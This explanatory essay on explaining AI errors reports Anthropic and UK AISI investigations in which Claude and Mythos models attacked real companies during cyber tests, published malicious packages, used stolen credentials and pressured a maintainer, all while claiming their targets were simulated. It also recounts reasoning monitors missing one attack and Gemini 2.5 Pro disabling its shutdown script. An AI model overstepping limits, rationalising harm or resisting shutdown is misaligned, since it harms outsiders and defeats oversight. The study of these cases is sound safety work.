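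For the September assessment, investigators read the models' written reasoning and interrupted copies of the transcripts to ask the models questions. They also edited transcripts and let the models continue, and used interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders. The edits are the most useful for identifying causes because they change one thing at a time and don't depend on a model's explanation of its own behavior.

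Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised the company as real. When investigators asked whether it had permission, it usually said yes, but when they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. An internal research model, by contrast, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation.

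| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Kept engaging with the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Fell to 23%, mostly reading without changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firmer ban from the person running the test | Fell to 0% |
| Internal model | Made the company look fictional | Backed off in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% before |
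| Internal model | Added a thought that the company was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Acknowledged this much more often, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Added an explicit statement that the server was real | Never uploaded the package by the original route |

A detector would have flagged all three models for the same offence, but the edits point to different causes. Opus 4.7 acted on an unfounded assumption about permission, so clearly stating what is off limits should prevent much of the harm. The internal model's behaviour depended on whether it believed its target was real, but its conclusions about this were unreliable. When investigators replayed its tests of the internet, it concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

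In the original transcript, the internal model stopped once it recognised a real company, which looked reassuring. But when the investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

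### Was Mythos 5 confused?

Simple confusion is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. Investigators took the outputs that the model had received from other systems and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model clearly identified such signs in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. With stronger evidence just before it committed to the malicious package, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs.

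Anthropic proposes two causes. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The company found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to avoid oversight, which counts against scheming. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 explicitly recognised its own reasoning as misleading.

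Both terms partly redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A more specific hypothesis is that the model continued because it had already started. To test this, the investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of runs. When three of the model's own steps came between the reminder and the next step, it stopped in 40%. This result also suggests that repeating a task's limits during long runs could help.

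The interpretability tools added little to this account. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these the autoencoder's text indicated that the surroundings were real. In 4% of its answers to questions about harm, the text repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the second finding: the model was writing an argument for continuing, so text about "building a justification" may just describe that argument. The company considers these results inconclusive on their own.

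Nobody has traced the bias to its origin in training. Investigators found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, but it didn't become more common as training went on. This suggests that the rewards didn't directly encourage it. Adding training tasks designed to improve alignment reduced the biased reasoning, so the company has a partial remedy even though it doesn't know the cause. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

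The model's false account of its situation would also have made the attack harder to detect. Anthropic tested monitors that search a model's written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the attack as no risk to real systems. Monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

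### A second team's investigation

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access this time, as was then its normal practice, and the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

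The institute's own investigation gives some independent support to Anthropic's account of biased reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

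This second finding is strong evidence that the model could recognise the harm, but weaker evidence that it did so when it attacked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model asked a direct question can draw conclusions from its whole context that it may not have drawn before. The distinction matters for the diagnosis because a model that overlooked the harm needs a reminder to consider it, whereas one that had already taken the harm into account would probably ignore the reminder.

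Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Testers can follow this advice before anyone knows why the model behaved as it did. If they accepted simulation as an excuse, a model could make any attack look innocent by describing its victims as simulated.

### Monitoring and finding causes

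Anthropic's interpretability team now treats detection and explanation as separate aims. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Such monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The work on root causes follows from the incidents, where investigators needed to know what had influenced the model's decisions and to explain it to the public.

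Tools that read a model's activations could help with both monitoring and investigating misbehavior. Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools for monitoring. Mistakes are easier to tolerate there, because a person can review what the tool flags. When a company investigates a single incident, a mistaken account of the model's reasons may lead it to fix the wrong thing, and it may not find out until the model misbehaves again.

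## What makes an explanation useful?

The apartment experiments showed that an explanation can identify the right cause and still not help anyone. Researchers have therefore proposed standards beyond faithfulness. Some researchers judge an explanation by how well it suits the person receiving it. Others judge it by the decisions it changes, the tests it passes or the simpler methods it outperforms.

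### One refusal, two answers

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what people expect from explanations. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. They expect to hear one or two causes out of many, often the unusual ones. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows, because explaining is part of a conversation.

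Suppose a bank scores loan applications with the equation

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in current job

where income and debt are in thousands of euros, and it approves any score of at least 60. An applicant earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and has been in her job for two years, so she scores 46. If she asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, it can answer that she needed €7,000 more income, about €4,700 less debt, or nearly three more years in her job. But she may ask why it approved a colleague with the same salary and time in the job, who owes €2,000 and scores 64. Then the only answer is her debt.

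Miller's account conflicts with the demand for completeness. A full causal account of a neural network, which Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, would be useless to this applicant. But a selective explanation can hide an error. Suppose the bank's record is wrong and she owes only €1,000, which would have given her a score of 67. The bank could still truthfully say that €7,000 more income would have got the recorded application approved. That answer is short and contrastive, but it leaves the mistake undiscovered, whereas a list of the bank's inputs would have revealed it. The bank chooses which cause to mention, and it may prefer one that doesn't invite a complaint.

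Different people need different information about the same kind of model. A developer wants to know whether the model wrongly refuses a whole group, such as people who have just returned to work after years of caring for children, and which change would stop this. A doctor looking at a patient's risk score wants to know whether it is based on facts that matter for that patient. According to Orgad and colleagues, a map of active pixels is of little use to a radiologist, as is knowing that two layers of a network interact to a developer. They add that policymakers need summaries of how fair a whole system is.

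The applicant's need has some legal backing in the European Union. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to say what would have changed the result.

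It is less clear when the right takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027.

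### Explanations that change a decision

Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps. Orgad and colleagues rate early circuit research, including the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, low on both dimensions, though they consider such exploratory work essential. One concrete use they cite is a project that estimated how each training example affected a robot's performance. By removing examples that hurt performance,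 the project's researchers achieved the best results to date with a third of the original data.

Their checklist asks researchers to:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. Say which decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action and measure its effects.
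5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Count it as a success only if it beats standard methods, works in varied settings, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations.

Researchers who aim to produce actionable work often fall short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

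This standard doesn't distinguish explaining an error from describing where it occurs. In the goblin case, OpenAI acted both when it found where the creatures clustered and when it found the cause. An action can also succeed when the explanation behind it is false, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of false heatmaps that still help users. Orgad and colleagues reply in part that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. This reply is more convincing when the action changes the model, as with the robot, than when it only changes how much people trust an output.

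### Three scientific standards

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they connect each property to a use.

Falsifiability matters most for debugging, when people already know about an error and want to fix it. An experiment must be able to refute a claim about the cause. Lee and colleagues say this requires a stable component, an intervention with predictable effects, and agreement on what would count as failure. Many proposed features don't qualify, because changing them affects several behaviours at once or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. Heatmaps often fail at an earlier step, because they may give researchers an intuition but no claim to test. A more successful example is a knee arthritis model that predicts features doctors recognise in an X-ray, then bases its assessment on them. When experts corrected the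 predicted features, the model's performance improved significantly.

Reproducibility matters when the output looks fine but the process behind it may be faulty. With no visible error to check against, an investigator needs a method that finds the same mechanism on every run and under small changes. The interpretation also has to hold on unfamiliar inputs, as with the neuron that might respond to doctors or to men.

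Prediction aims to find errors that nobody has seen yet. Researchers would study a model's internal behaviour on ordinary inputs, work out which other inputs should cause errors, and test the model on those before release. The three-bathroom apartment is a simple example.

By these standards, we would reject the claim that a feature for cryptographic keys caused GPT-2's trouble with "the keys", because removing the feature didn't help. We would accept, at least for debugging, the claim that misleading parameter names caused Gemma's mistake about a piece of code, because an experiment could have refuted that claim but didn't.

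The three standards are less suited to explanations that cite a single mistake in the input. "The bank recorded the wrong debt" is easy to refute if it is false, and the applicant can act on it, but it can't be used to predict how the model will treat anyone else. A claim about a neuron could meet all three standards and still not help the applicant.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks whether an explanation method does something that simpler methods can't. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, which is a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

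The DeepMind team's main example is a set of alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of them because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was also very incomplete. The DeepMind team warns that it is hard to check whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the recognition or is a side effect of the intervention.

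DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders led it to this approach. The team spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with few features, but couldn't tell how useful an improvement on that measure was. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request was harmful. They expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable features to do better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of disguised request. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations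 closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders helped the researchers notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor data.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a wider range of methods on two Gemma models and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One task was to detect whether a text contained the concept. The other was steering, which means making the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the researchers combined the ratings:

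score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A 0 on any rating makes the whole score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
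| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

An answer with no 0 on any of the three ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six answers failed completely on at least one rating. Poor descriptions account for much of the autoencoders' weakness in detection, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised their detection score to 0.917, though it didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. Similarly, probe directions that detected false answers had failed to correct them.

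Better descriptions can also help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the topic tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. On several of these sites' topics, the features steered about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is biased towards the autoencoders, because prompting also improved with the simpler topics, and LoRA might have too.

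Steering, however, tests control, which doesn't require an explanation. Someone can get a model to mention baseball by asking, without learning how it represents baseball. Detecting harmful requests doesn't require an explanation either. The DeepMind team recommends building a dataset when researchers know what they are looking for, and reserving sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Explaining an error often requires that kind of discovery, which *AxBench* wasn't designed to measure. But auditors looking for hidden behaviours in AuditBench got little benefit from autoencoders, so their value for discovery is uncertain too.

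### The case for understanding first

Some researchers think that judging every project by its early uses will prevent the most important discoveries. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points to cases where understanding has already been useful. For example, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led other researchers to build better versions of a different type of language model.

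*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and together they may mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. A similar view of a network would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model would act the same whether or not it was scheming. Understanding why a fix works would also help developers judge whether it will work on later models.

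The post reports some progress. Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 finds a name. The OpenAI researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they trained new models to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't yet explain the models that people use. According to the post, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

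*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) offers a more optimistic reason to study networks directly. Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Researchers drew that conclusion after finding neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. He says architectural problems and weak tools had made one early image network look incoherent. After ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

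He thinks most of the remaining mixtures develop from related ideas. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy" or "diy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues found that about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

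If Cammarata is right, the poor results for sparse autoencoders are evidence against an unnecessary method, and give little reason to doubt that researchers can understand networks. He says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only part of explaining an error, because researchers still have to find out which neurons caused it.

Other critics object to the proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have a number to improve, they pursue it at the expense of understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can make up thoughts for the model it describes and doesn't show which part of an activation led to which words. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that using a signal to correct models gives the models an incentive to hide whatever the signal detects.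 Jiang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a coding agent against a weak cheating detector.

The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now". It also says undirected research may well produce the biggest breakthroughs and some of the field should pursue it, but it thinks too many researchers already do because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a task that could test the result. The task can be about understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving people. According to the same post, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic finds such tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not much help while he is looking for it.

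Another commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post doubts that full understanding is possible. The commenter argues that models contain too much detail for one person to hold in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. They also ask how seeking full understanding differs from the pragmatic approach if the goal is only to be more reliable than other methods.

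### Why Gemini disabled its shutdown script

The DeepMind team also investigated an error that shows the difference between these standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it received a message that the machine would shut down once it requested the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script so that it could finish, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, though its behaviour could look like self-protection. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

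| Standard | Verdict on "Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions" |
|---|---|
| Fit to the listener | Good for a developer who asks why it disabled the script instead of stopping |
| Actionability | High: the change to the prompt is specific and it worked |
| Falsifiability | Passes: Gemini could have kept disabling the script |
| Reproducibility | Depends on whether the same change works in other tasks |
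| Prediction | Partial: expect trouble wherever a task conflicts with shutdown, but not how often |
| Advantage over simple methods | The simple methods were enough, so no special tool was needed |
| Full understanding | Fails: it gives no account of the computation |

The standards conflict because fixing the problem doesn't prove that confusion caused it. Gemini may have understood both instructions and preferred to finish the maths until told which mattered more, and the new prompt would have worked in that case too. It might also have worked on a model that wanted to avoid shutdown but suspected a test.

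These differences matter to someone who wants to know whether Gemini would resist shutdown elsewhere, but not to a developer who only wants the script to run. One first test would be to schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. If Gemini still disabled the script, the conflict with the maths could not be the reason. If it complied, the result would be evidence against a general aversion to shutdown, but it would not show whether Gemini had originally been confused or had put the maths first.
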